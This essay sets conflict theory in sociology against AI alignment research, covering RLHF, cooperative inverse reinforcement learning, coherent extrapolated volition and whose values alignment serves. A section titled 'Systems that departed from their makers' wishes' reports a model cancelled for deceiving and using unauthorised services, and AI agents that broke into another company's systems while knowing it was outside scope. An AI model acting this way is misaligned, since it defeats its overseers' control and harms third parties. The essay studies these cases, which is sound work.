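# Conflict Theories of Technology and the Framing of AI Alignment

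## Alignment research and conflict theory in outline

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get AI systems to act on the intentions or values of some person or group. Alignment researchers often call these "human values" or "human intentions". Conflict theory is a family of sociological theories that explain social order as the result of struggle between groups with opposed interests and unequal power. Conflict theorists, and scholars in two neighbouring traditions, reply that humans want different and often incompatible things. They add that talk of human values hides whose wishes a system carries out, and that AI designs can help some groups rule others.

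### What alignment researchers do

Researchers define alignment in several ways, and some of the definitions conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match those its creators or operators intend. Scientists still know little about what goals or values present systems have, if any, so in practice much research aims only at behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes further uses of the word. Some writers call an AI aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, and others when its visible behaviour fits what users or developers desire. Users and developers are different people, so a claim that a system is aligned is incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

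In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, alignment means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. In the broad sense, called value alignment, it means that the system acts on human values or on what is good for people in general. Software that helps a landlord evict tenants faster may be fully intent-aligned with the landlord, but whether it is value-aligned also depends on what happens to the tenants.

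Alignment researchers have borrowed the word "principal" from economics, where it means a person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) names two sources of misalignment in these terms: objectives that people specify wrongly, and information that only one party has. Either can cause misalignment even when a system has a single principal and there is no political dispute.

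A well-known example of a badly specified objective comes from CoastRunners, a game in which players race boats round a course and earn points by hitting targets on the way. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play it. Everyone involved agreed that the program should race well, but the researchers rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while the boat caught fire and ran into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average, without finishing the course.

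A game has a score, but nobody can write down a points system for helpful or honest answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits the method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. First, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are asked to compare answers because they are inconsistent when they score them numerically.

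Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A one-point gap raises it to 73 per cent, and a two-point gap raises it to 88 per cent.

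Finally, the engineers train the language model against the reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this step as making preferred answers more probable and others less so. The reward model scores answers in place of people, which saves a great deal of human labour, and engineers can refine it later with new comparisons.

Because the stand-in is imperfect, a language model can learn to earn high scores with answers that people would not want on reflection, much as the boat earned points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers this problem under reward hacking and Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Engineers commonly respond with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

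The formula also has no term for who made the choice. If half the raters pick A because it serves their interests and half pick B because it serves theirs, the reward model learns equal scores for A and B, just as it would if no rater could tell the answers apart.

### Consensus and conflict in sociology

Social theorists have long disputed whether a society rests mainly on agreement or on coercion. McGraw Hill's textbook summary *Structural Functionalism, Neofunctionalism, and Conflict Theory* distinguishes consensus theorists, who explain social order by shared norms and values, from conflict theorists, who explain it by the control that dominant groups have over subordinate ones. Structural functionalism, the leading consensus theory, dominated sociology after the Second World War and is now mostly of historical interest. It remains a useful contrast because people still assume shared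 values when they speak of the values of a whole society.

Talcott Parsons, its best-known exponent, began with the problem that when two people deal with each other, what each should do depends on what the other will do and expects. He argued that such dealings become stable only when both people judge conduct by the same standards. People come to value these standards for their own sake. Others also reward those who conform and punish those who don't, so self-interest and duty come to favor the same conduct. Parsons treated complete agreement as a limiting case, so the fact that real societies quarrel does not refute him. He claimed that no society could last without a good measure of common values.

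Marx and Engels, in *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, had taken the opposite view in 1848: all recorded history was a history of class struggle. What mattered was who owned the means of production, such as factories and machines. Under capitalism society was splitting into owners and wage workers, who could live only while they found work, and found work only while their labour increased the owners' capital. Owners drilled the workers in their factories like soldiers under officers and sergeants. In the early stages workers smashed the machines, and Marx and Engels thought this the wrong target, since the trouble lay in the conditions under which people owned and used them. Later the workers formed unions and won laws such as the limit of ten hours on the working day. (Marx also had a theory of ideology, on which a ruling class passes off its own interest as everyone's.)

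Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, gave later conflict theorists their vocabulary. He defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. Authority is narrower, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has power over them, but it has authority only if it gives orders that they obey as orders. Habit and self-interest are seldom enough to keep people obedient, so rulers also encourage the belief that their rule is legitimate. That belief can rest on law, tradition or the leader's seemingly exceptional gifts.

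On this account, consent does not cancel authority. A factory worker who signs a contract freely and may resign is still under the employer's authority. Weber makes a similar point about rulers who are formally the servants of those they rule.

C. Wright Mills (1956), in *The Power Elite*, asked who held such positions in the United States. His answer was a fairly small group at the top of three hierarchies: the large corporations, the federal government and the armed forces. Two or three hundred giant companies dominated the economy by then, and decisions in any of the three domains affected the others, so the people in charge tended to coordinate. This did not require a conspiracy. Members of the elite were often unsure of their own influence, and their power came from the posts they held. Mills wrote that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless if they were taken away from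 their institutions. Parsons objected that this view of power counted only what one group gains by thwarting another and left out a society's capacity to get things done that its members generally want. The objection has force, though somebody still has to direct that capacity.

Ralf Dahrendorf (1959), in *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society*, made Marx's theory a special case of a broader one. In any organisation with authority, such as a firm, state or church, those who command have an interest in keeping the arrangement and those who obey have an interest in changing it, whether or not they are aware of these interests. The two groups become organised opponents only once they have leaders, a set of ideas and the freedom to associate. Wealth varies by degree, but authority divides each organisation into those who have it and those who don't. The division is separate in each organisation,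 so a cabinet minister may be an ordinary member of a church.

In Dahrendorf's theory, Marx's two hostile camps appear only when four conditions hold: people cannot move between classes, the same people hold authority, property and status, the rulers of industry also rule the state, and there is no accepted procedure for settling disputes. Trade unions, elections and social mobility weakened all four after Marx's time. Conflict grew milder, as Dahrendorf would expect, but did not end. Critics are partly right that the theory assumes the primacy of authority without demonstrating it. If a class is defined as one side of an authority relation, then classes exist wherever authority does, and no evidence could show otherwise. But the claims about when conflict turns violent and when it subsides can be tested against evidence, and they are the more valuable part of the theory.

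### One strike, two descriptions

In 1953 communist East Germany's ruling party demanded ten per cent more output from workers for the same hours and pay, according to the Goethe-Institut's *East German Uprising of 1953 Revolt of June 17th*. On 16 June building workers in East Berlin walked off their sites. About 10,000 people were marching by the time they reached the House of Ministries, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. They called on the government to resign and hold free elections. Tens of thousands demonstrated the next day.

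A consensus theorist might begin with the idea of a fair day's work. Managers and builders shared some idea of how much labour a wage should buy, and both had reason to want a working economy. The new quota broke with that shared idea, and the party had not won acceptance for another. On this view, the walkout was a sign of strain, and the remedy was to bring expectations back into line by consulting the workers, explaining the shortage, and perhaps lowering the quota or paying for the extra bricks.

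A conflict theorist starts with who set the quota and who had to lay the bricks. More output at the same pay helped the officials responsible for the economic plan at the expense of the workers who carried it out. Both sides understood this well enough, so better explanations would have settled little. The builders had kept working because none of them could safely refuse alone, and they stopped when enough of them refused together. On this account, it is unsurprising that a protest about quotas became a demand for elections, since the workers wanted a say over the people who commanded them.

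The second description fits this case better. A consensus theorist can say that common values had already broken down in East Germany, but that only redescribes the strike without explaining it. Dahrendorf, who used the strike as an example, still thought sociologists need both theories. He found the consensus account adequate for explaining, for example, why large firms had begun to appoint personnel managers.

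The strike also helps show the difference between Marx and Dahrendorf. The East German state had taken most large industry out of private hands, so if private ownership divides people into classes, the conflict should have faded. A Marxist can answer that party officials controlled the building sites as fully as any capitalist would have. This is a fair answer, but it concedes much to Dahrendorf because it explains the conflict by control over other people's work rather than by legal ownership.

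### Two neighbouring traditions

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how societies shape science and technology, and how these shape societies in turn. Langdon Winner, for instance, asked whether a technical design can itself be political.

Critical theory began between the two world wars with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and social scientists. Critical theorists study how accepted forms of reason and knowledge help sustain domination, and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg has applied this approach to technical standards.

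### Three questions for judging a critique

An accurate critique of alignment research should acknowledge that researchers have noticed human disagreement. The RLHF chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, has a section on disagreement among annotators, the people who make the comparisons. It is much safer to criticise researchers for seldom asking whose values to use. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, calls that question under-examined.

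One way to analyse a fault is to ask whether it would remain if different people owned the system. The boat in CoastRunners would still have circled its lagoon if a workers' cooperative had owned it. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards its owner's products might well stop doing so under another owner. The answer is a poor measure of how serious a fault is, but a good guide to where to look for a remedy, whether in property and competition law, in the design, or, as in East Berlin, in the rules about who may give orders to whom. The answer can be hard to find, because owners influence a design from the beginning and nobody can rerun the history of a technology under different owners.

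*Would accepting the critique change what a researcher or an institution does?* A research team that learns its raters all come from one social group can recruit others, or fit separate reward models and compare them. A company can let outsiders see and dispute the instructions it gives to raters, and a government can require it to. By itself, the claim that all technology serves the powerful, whatever its design, gives none of them a reason to choose one action over another. The claim may still be true, because this question tests only whether a critique is useful.

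## Whose goals alignment research takes as its target

Alignment researchers differ on whose goals they take as the target. Some choose the wishes of a single operator, some choose what humanity would want after long reflection, and some choose the pooled judgments of hired raters. These targets require very different amounts of agreement among people, so the common charge that alignment researchers assume humans share the same goals has to be tested against what each researcher wrote.

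### One operator

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper behind RLHF, defined alignment narrowly, requiring only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant trying hard to help someone. The assistant might buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. His definition does not cover the problem of working out which things are right.

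This definition does not assume that people share a common purpose, and it applies whether the operator's goals are good or bad. It does require the operator to want something definite enough to act on, and Christiano admitted that this idea needed a good deal of clarifying. The idea is even harder to apply to a company, whose owners, managers and staff may want different things. Critics can fairly ask whether anyone should study so narrow a problem on its own.

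In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already modeled much the same relationship mathematically, as a game between a human and a robot. Before play starts, a value θ (theta), which describes what the human cares about, is drawn at random. Only the human sees θ. On each turn both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, so the robot has no separate goal. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

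Their example involves office supplies. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth this much to the human:

θp + (1 − θ)q

The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed the human was simply making the item they preferred would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, use the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second, so the shared reward alone gives the human a reason to teach.

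The model does not work for two people with conflicting goals. Suppose one person wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, so that no single θ describes them both, and the robot can make either 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If it gives their wishes equal weight, it should make 50 of each, which scores 100 against 90 for the paperclips alone. If it counts the first person's wishes twice, it should make 90 paperclips, which scores 180 against 150. The game does not supply the weights, so somebody outside it has to choose them. Each person may also gain by misleading the robot, which neither would do if they shared a reward.

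Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in their abstract about aligning a robot with "the humans in its environment", but they model alignment as a game between a robot and one human. They mention, as an interesting extension, a robot that serves a group of people who "may have competing objectives". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games and could therefore handle larger ones, but still with one human. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) say in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of alignment involves one person and one agent. Leaving disagreement out of a model is different from denying that it exists, but the change from "humans" to one human makes the omission easy to miss.

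Assuming a single human also affects what researchers count as a cause of failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that in economics, an employee may work against an employer because the employee has desires too. They attribute all misalignment in AI to the robot's ignorance of what the human wants, because a robot has only the goals that people give it. That is plausible when there is one human, but a robot serving two might still have to disappoint one of them even if it knew everything about both.

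### Humanity after reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of everyone. He gives the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting Fred's volition. The proposal extends the idea to all of humankind. The AI would model each person in as much detail as it needed and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where the results agreed.

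Yudkowsky did not expect people to agree on everything. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Where it could not predict what humanity would decide, it would leave the options open, and if the calculation proved too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response, treats a failure to converge as the likely outcome. The proposal therefore depends on enough people agreeing on enough for the AI to begin. Whether reflection would bring people together is a separate dispute.

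The plan protects minorities less than a summary of it suggests. Yudkowsky thought it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' own values on the world. As a safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could answer only yes or no. In the same document, he made the rules that gave weight to strong opposition optional, because he feared that having to compromise would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

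A conflict theorist would examine how the plan treats politics. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. He argued that even al-Qaeda programmers, if they were careful enough to fear their own mistakes, would include all of humanity, since that is the advice they would want an atheist American programmer to follow. This argument may persuade builders who doubt themselves, but it won't persuade people who simply want to rule, and Yudkowsky set them aside before asking whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He thought speculation about what the AI would decide distracted from technical work. Members of a mailing list had to donate $10 to his institute to speculate for 48 hours, though they could point out problems for free. He did concede that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision" by the programmers.

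### Hired raters

RLHF has a more modest target, the choices of whichever people a company recruits to compare answers. Its basic form fits a single scoring model to all the raters' choices, so either the raters must broadly agree or the developer must accept some blend of their views. How that blend affects minorities is a separate mathematical question. Of the targets described here, this one depends most on agreement, and it is the one developers have used in real products.

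In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a version of the language model GPT-3. In a passage that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes, they acknowledged that this fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### A count of 94 papers

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Andrew Smart and colleagues tried to find out what most researchers do, which a few well-known texts cannot show. They began with four "seed" papers, each with more than a thousand citations: the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, two papers from the AI company Anthropic on building a helpful and harmless assistant, and the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds and sorted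 them by citation count. After dropping papers that mention value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about how it treats values.

The table gives their main results, with the rate at which annotators gave the same answer to each question.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% |
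| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Describes values "thinly" | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51.0% |

Utility maximisation means choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale. A thin description of values treats them as inputs to a calculation, while a thick one presents them as part of the life of a particular society. Only 3 per cent of the papers gave thick descriptions.

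The 82 per cent partly reflects the choice of seeds, since researchers who cite papers on learning from preferences are likely to use that approach themselves. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because RLHF has it built in. Yudkowsky's proposal and the 2016 robot game could not have entered the sample, since both are older than the seeds. The sample also stops in 2024, so it misses later work on representing several groups at once.

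The annotation is less reliable than the text suggests. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen items in their table average about 70 per cent. The annotators settled some disagreements by discussion, which may account for the difference. On the last two findings above, they gave the same answer only about half the time, so both findings are weak evidence. The figures on raters are also inconsistent. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers stated how many raters they used, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, but the sample contains only 94.

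The 91 per cent figure is the most relevant to the charge that alignment research assumes agreement, and it is fairly sound. Agreement on that question was 80 per cent, and researchers who use learning from preferences can say whose preferences they used, as Ouyang and colleagues did in one sentence. Dale and Saad also observe, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, that the meaning of "human values" often remains intuitive.

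Smart and colleagues take the failure to name a group as a sign that researchers think of values as universal, but two of the passages they quote point to a different explanation. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their approach would suit any ethical outlook and any user's preferences, given enough feedback. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not need to settle human values, or how to combine them, before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. These researchers knew about the question of whose values to use and postponed it. Smart and colleagues reply that methods become harder to change in the meantime, which is a better criticism than the charge that researchers believe everyone wants the same things.

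### "With which humans?"

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, posted on alignment researchers' own forums, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) argued that these researchers tend to picture aligning AI with either one user or all 7.8 billion people, and to neglect the cases in between. His examples include a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and a system that gives tactical advice to an American platoon. The Pentagon pays for the platoon's system, but it learns from the lieutenant and the sergeants. Its advice affects the ordinary soldiers, a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians. Miller asked whether such a system should follow its buyer, its most frequent user, the people it affects most, or whoever might sue.

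One reader answered that an AI with a buyer may as well do what its buyer wants, including an AI that an army buys to control its tanks. The reader worried more about AI that research laboratories might build to reshape the world, but thought that even such an AI could do much that would please almost everyone, such as saving a person dying of cancer. Miller replied that people cannot even agree to put serious public money into longevity research.

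Another reader compared the debate to arguing over a rocket's destination before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller thought the destination was well worth arguing about if most people would enjoy seeing the rocket rain fire on their enemies. The reader answered that a rocket meant for the galaxy can also come down on a city. A commenter on Miller's post quoted a similar view about timing, that once AI can stop the spread of technology that would destroy the world, humanity can take as long as it likes with everything else.

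A researcher who signed as Koen wrote that many technical researchers stick to the one-user and all-humanity cases because these let them avoid politics, at which they expect to be bad. Koen added that AI fairness researchers, who met at the FAccT conference, already discussed "aligned with whom" in sophisticated ways, but people worried about catastrophic risk seldom counted them as alignment researchers.

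Miller goes too far when he says that full alignment with humanity would require humanity to become a single organism without internal conflicts. People can agree on some limits while they disagree about most other things. One reader proposed an AI that obeys the relevant authority within such limits, set by international human rights law. Another objected that this law is so weak in practice that strict obedience to it would itself be a drastic change. But the reply that a tank may follow its buyer concedes what interests a conflict theorist, because it answers Miller's question in favour of the buyer over the people facing the tank.

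### Locating a complaint

Two years before Miller's post, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asked whose values AI should follow and who has the right to decide. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, split alignment into a technical question, how to make an AI reliably act on certain values or principles, and a normative one, which values or principles those should be. He doubted what he called the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise a total. This suits utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, better than it suits believers in rights, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total.

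Gabriel also saw that inequality can enter through the data. People who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. An AI that learns from their choices may then mistake deprivation for contentment. He was wary of apparent consensus as well. A survey of 84 AI ethics documents, the largest share of them produced by companies, had found them converging on principles such as fairness and transparency. But people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness covers who profits from it. Gabriel concluded that the main task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

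Travis LaCroix thinks the split between technical and normative questions leaves out struggles over who has the authority to set the goal. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which he presented at FAccT in 2026, he sorts failures along three axes. The objectives and information axes cover the two sources of misalignment described earlier, badly specified goals and information that only one party has. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix argues that Gabriel's two questions, what the goal should be and how to build it in, both belong mainly to the objectives axis. This is a little hard on Gabriel, who did ask who has the right to decide. Still, the distinction between choosing a goal and having the authority to set it is useful. Dahrendorf would have recognised it, since two groups can hold the same moral beliefs and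 still fight over which of them gives the orders.

LaCroix also claims that there are almost no preferences everyone shares, so nobody could align an AI with humanity's values in any useful detail. That follows only if the AI must act solely on shared preferences. Yudkowsky's proposal, for example, did not require this, since it let strong wishes outweigh weak ones.

The landlord's eviction software, mentioned earlier, can be sound on two axes and fail on the third. Suppose the landlord wants to remove tenants who owe rent, and the software picks out exactly those tenants and files the correct papers. Its objective then matches the landlord's. Suppose also that anyone, including the tenants, can inspect the software and check every decision, so there is no information problem. The tenants still lose their homes sooner. A right to a hearing before eviction might help them, but better training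 or a clearer explanation of the software would not.

The example also exposes a weakness in the scheme. The software's objective is sound only if the landlord's goals are the ones that count. If the tenants' goals count instead, the software fails on the objectives axis too. LaCroix presents the axes as separable in analysis, but nobody can score a system on objectives without first choosing a principal.

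Some systems have faults on every axis, such as the software police forces use to forecast where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Heavily patrolled districts produce more arrests, so the software recommends more patrols there, which lead to more arrests. On LaCroix's account, the software has a poor measure of its goal, the records don't show how they came about, and the residents it affects most have the least power to correct it. A police chief could fix the first fault by finding a better measure of crime, but the residents would still have no say in how the police used the forecasts.

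## Can control of AI be separated from the question of who controls it?

LaCroix treats the choice of principal as a source of failure separate from the technical ones. Many alignment researchers would deal with the technical problems first because they think people can study how to make an AI follow anyone's intentions without deciding whose intentions it should follow. Christiano's definition of alignment relies on this separation claim, since the definition applies to any operator with any goal.

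The claim that the two questions can be separated is modest when it only divides labour, as when an engineer designs brakes without deciding who may drive. It becomes much stronger for a system so capable that people could not stop it. Suppose a company, a government and a trade union all want to command such a system, and nobody knows how to make it follow instructions reliably. The system does something else whichever of them gives the orders, so their contest does not affect the outcome. If that outcome is everyone's death, shareholders and workers both die. In Weber's terms, the three have no authority to fight over, because the system obeys none of them.

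The argument for separating the two questions is that even bitter rivals share an interest in learning to control AI, and can go back to fighting over who controls it afterwards. This holds only if nobody can direct the system, the harm reaches everyone, and the contest over who controls AI doesn't affect the chance of controlling it. The last condition is the most doubtful, because rivals who fear each other may cut corners on safety.

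### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which is with society's goals. Direct alignment is close to intent alignment. Social alignment is close to value alignment and takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

In one example, Ted builds software to screen job applications and leaves out the applicants' race because he wants it to be unbiased. The software picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the software does not do what Ted wants. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts so as to maximise people's use of a social network. He learns that it is making them more politically polarised, and he carries on. The system does what Mark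 wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mark builds the same system and is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit classify this as a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects are identical in the two stories, so an outsider who studied only those could not tell which kind of failure had occurred. The answer depends on what Mark wanted, and after a scandal he has a strong incentive to say he was dismayed, whether or not he was.

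In direct alignment, the operator works out a goal and conveys it to the system, which turns it into suitable actions. Social alignment takes the same three steps, and only the first differs, because the goal has to reflect the wishes of many people. This is a good argument that control of AI can be separated from the question of who controls it. A legislature can order banks to use lending software that ignores race, but the order achieves nothing if engineers cannot make the software comply, so borrowers need working controls as much as banks do.

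Korinek and Balwit still expect direct alignment to get more attention than social alignment. A developer has to solve direct alignment to get what it wants from its own system, whereas social alignment "may be an afterthought". This neglects externalities, which are effects on other people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit discuss remedies including bans, taxes, impact assessments, and rules that apply to AI systems themselves as well as to their operators.

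Korinek and Balwit do not expect a society to rank every possible outcome. They call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings that people generally agree on, and they suggest that almost everyone in the world agrees on avoiding human extinction. The standard gives much less guidance in ordinary conflicts. A company's AI that takes customers from a rival meets it, because most societies allow competition. The landlord's eviction software would probably meet it too, since the law permits evictions and people disagree about them. Where people are divided, the operator can do as it likes until somebody makes a rule, which favours whoever already owns the software. Korinek and Balwit do say that settling such disputes is a basic aim of governance. They also warn against relying on a benevolent operator, who would become a dictator after misjudging what people want or failing to notice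 that people had changed their minds.

### Systems that departed from their makers' wishes

If AI systems already did what their makers wanted, there would be little left to separate from the question of who controls them, but in 2026 some did not. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to hide what it had and had not done during its tasks and used outside services without authorisation.

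A more serious case came earlier in the year, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only a week later and then paused the training of new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", but the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue.

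That note is better evidence of misalignment than the damage is. Großmann points out that people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards that makes almost any harm look unintended, and he recommends judging a system by a target set beforehand. Here the limits of the task were clear enough for the agent to write them down before it continued.

OpenAI was able to withhold one model and stop training others, so neither case comes close to the situation in which nobody can control AI. But both show that a leading developer cannot yet count on its models to obey. A publicly owned laboratory would have had the same trouble with a model that concealed its actions, so this fault, unlike Mark's indifference to polarisation, would not obviously be fixed by a change of owner. The intrusion also shows that a failure of control need not harm everyone equally. OpenAI lost two weeks of training,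 while Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents, suffered the break-in.

### The order of work and the division of risk

Critics can accept all of this and still object to studying control first. The choice of problem affects where money and talented people go, and control is the problem customers and investors will pay to solve. An obedient system is immediately useful to the company that buys it, but the people it affects may have to wait for a law or a public outcry before it serves their interests. Obedient systems can even be dangerous, since someone might use them to seize power. A researcher with no political purpose may therefore help some groups before others.

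This is correct about the effects of the choice, but it does not show that the choice is wrong. A doctor who treats the most urgent patient first also decides whose needs come first, and can defend the decision. Whether alignment researchers have a similar defence depends on how likely and how near a loss of control is, compared with the harm people will do with systems they control. Someone who thinks a loss of control is a remote danger has good reason to want the money spent elsewhere.

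A danger that everyone shares can also come with very unequal rewards. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make its owners immensely rich. An owner may accept those odds, but a farmer who expects to live much as before bears the same risk for no gain. Both rank extinction last, as Korinek and Balwit would expect, yet they disagree about whether to go ahead. Precautions also affect people unequally, because a pause may deprive the leading company of its lead and a sick person of a treatment that AI would have helped to find. Governments face the same temptation as the owner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

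### Aligned systems in an unsafe society

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that even well-aligned systems can together produce an unsafe society. Sending hundreds of comments to a public consultation used to take a lot of work. Once AI makes this easy, users whose assistants are each obeying a lawful request can together overwhelm the office that has to read the comments. Großmann also gives the example of police forecasting, where a feedback loop can escalate even when the police accurately record the crime they see, because they see only the districts they visit.

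Großmann also cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues that compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all using models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the principles. As Großmann concedes, none of the studies in the paper established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the studies do not prove that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group. The consultation example does not depend on such proof, because no assistant in it does anything its user would object to.

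People could easily read too much into the title's other claim, that alignment is not solvable. Großmann gathers mathematical results that no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex system will behave as specified in every situation. These are worst-case results, and the paper allows that engineers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. It adds that near-perfection may not be enough for a very widely used system. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

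None of this refutes the claim that control is necessary, since control can be necessary without being sufficient. If control turned out to be impossible, the natural conclusion would be that nobody should build the systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants to halt AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann objects to the word "until" because it implies that people can solve alignment once and then carry on, and fears that waiting for a solution will delay measures that institutions already need. This is a sound objection to a timetable that puts politics after engineering. Großmann still accepts that much alignment research is useful for understanding how models fail.

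### A race between two developers

The separation claim is weakest where the struggle for control makes a loss of control more likely. A small game makes the mechanism plain.

In a simple model, two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. If they avoid catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a developer minds losing to the other. A catastrophe gives both of them 0. At e = 0 neither minds who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 if both are careful, 0.7 if one rushes and 0.5 if both rush. A developer who rushes alone has a 0.9 chance of winning, and if both make the same choice the odds are even. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real company.

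If S is the chance of survival and w is a developer's chance of winning, its expected payoff is:

S × (1 − (1 − w)e)

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.9 − 0.45e | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Rush | Careful | 0.7 − 0.07e | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.63 |
| Careful | Rush | 0.7 − 0.63e | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.07 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.5 − 0.25e | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

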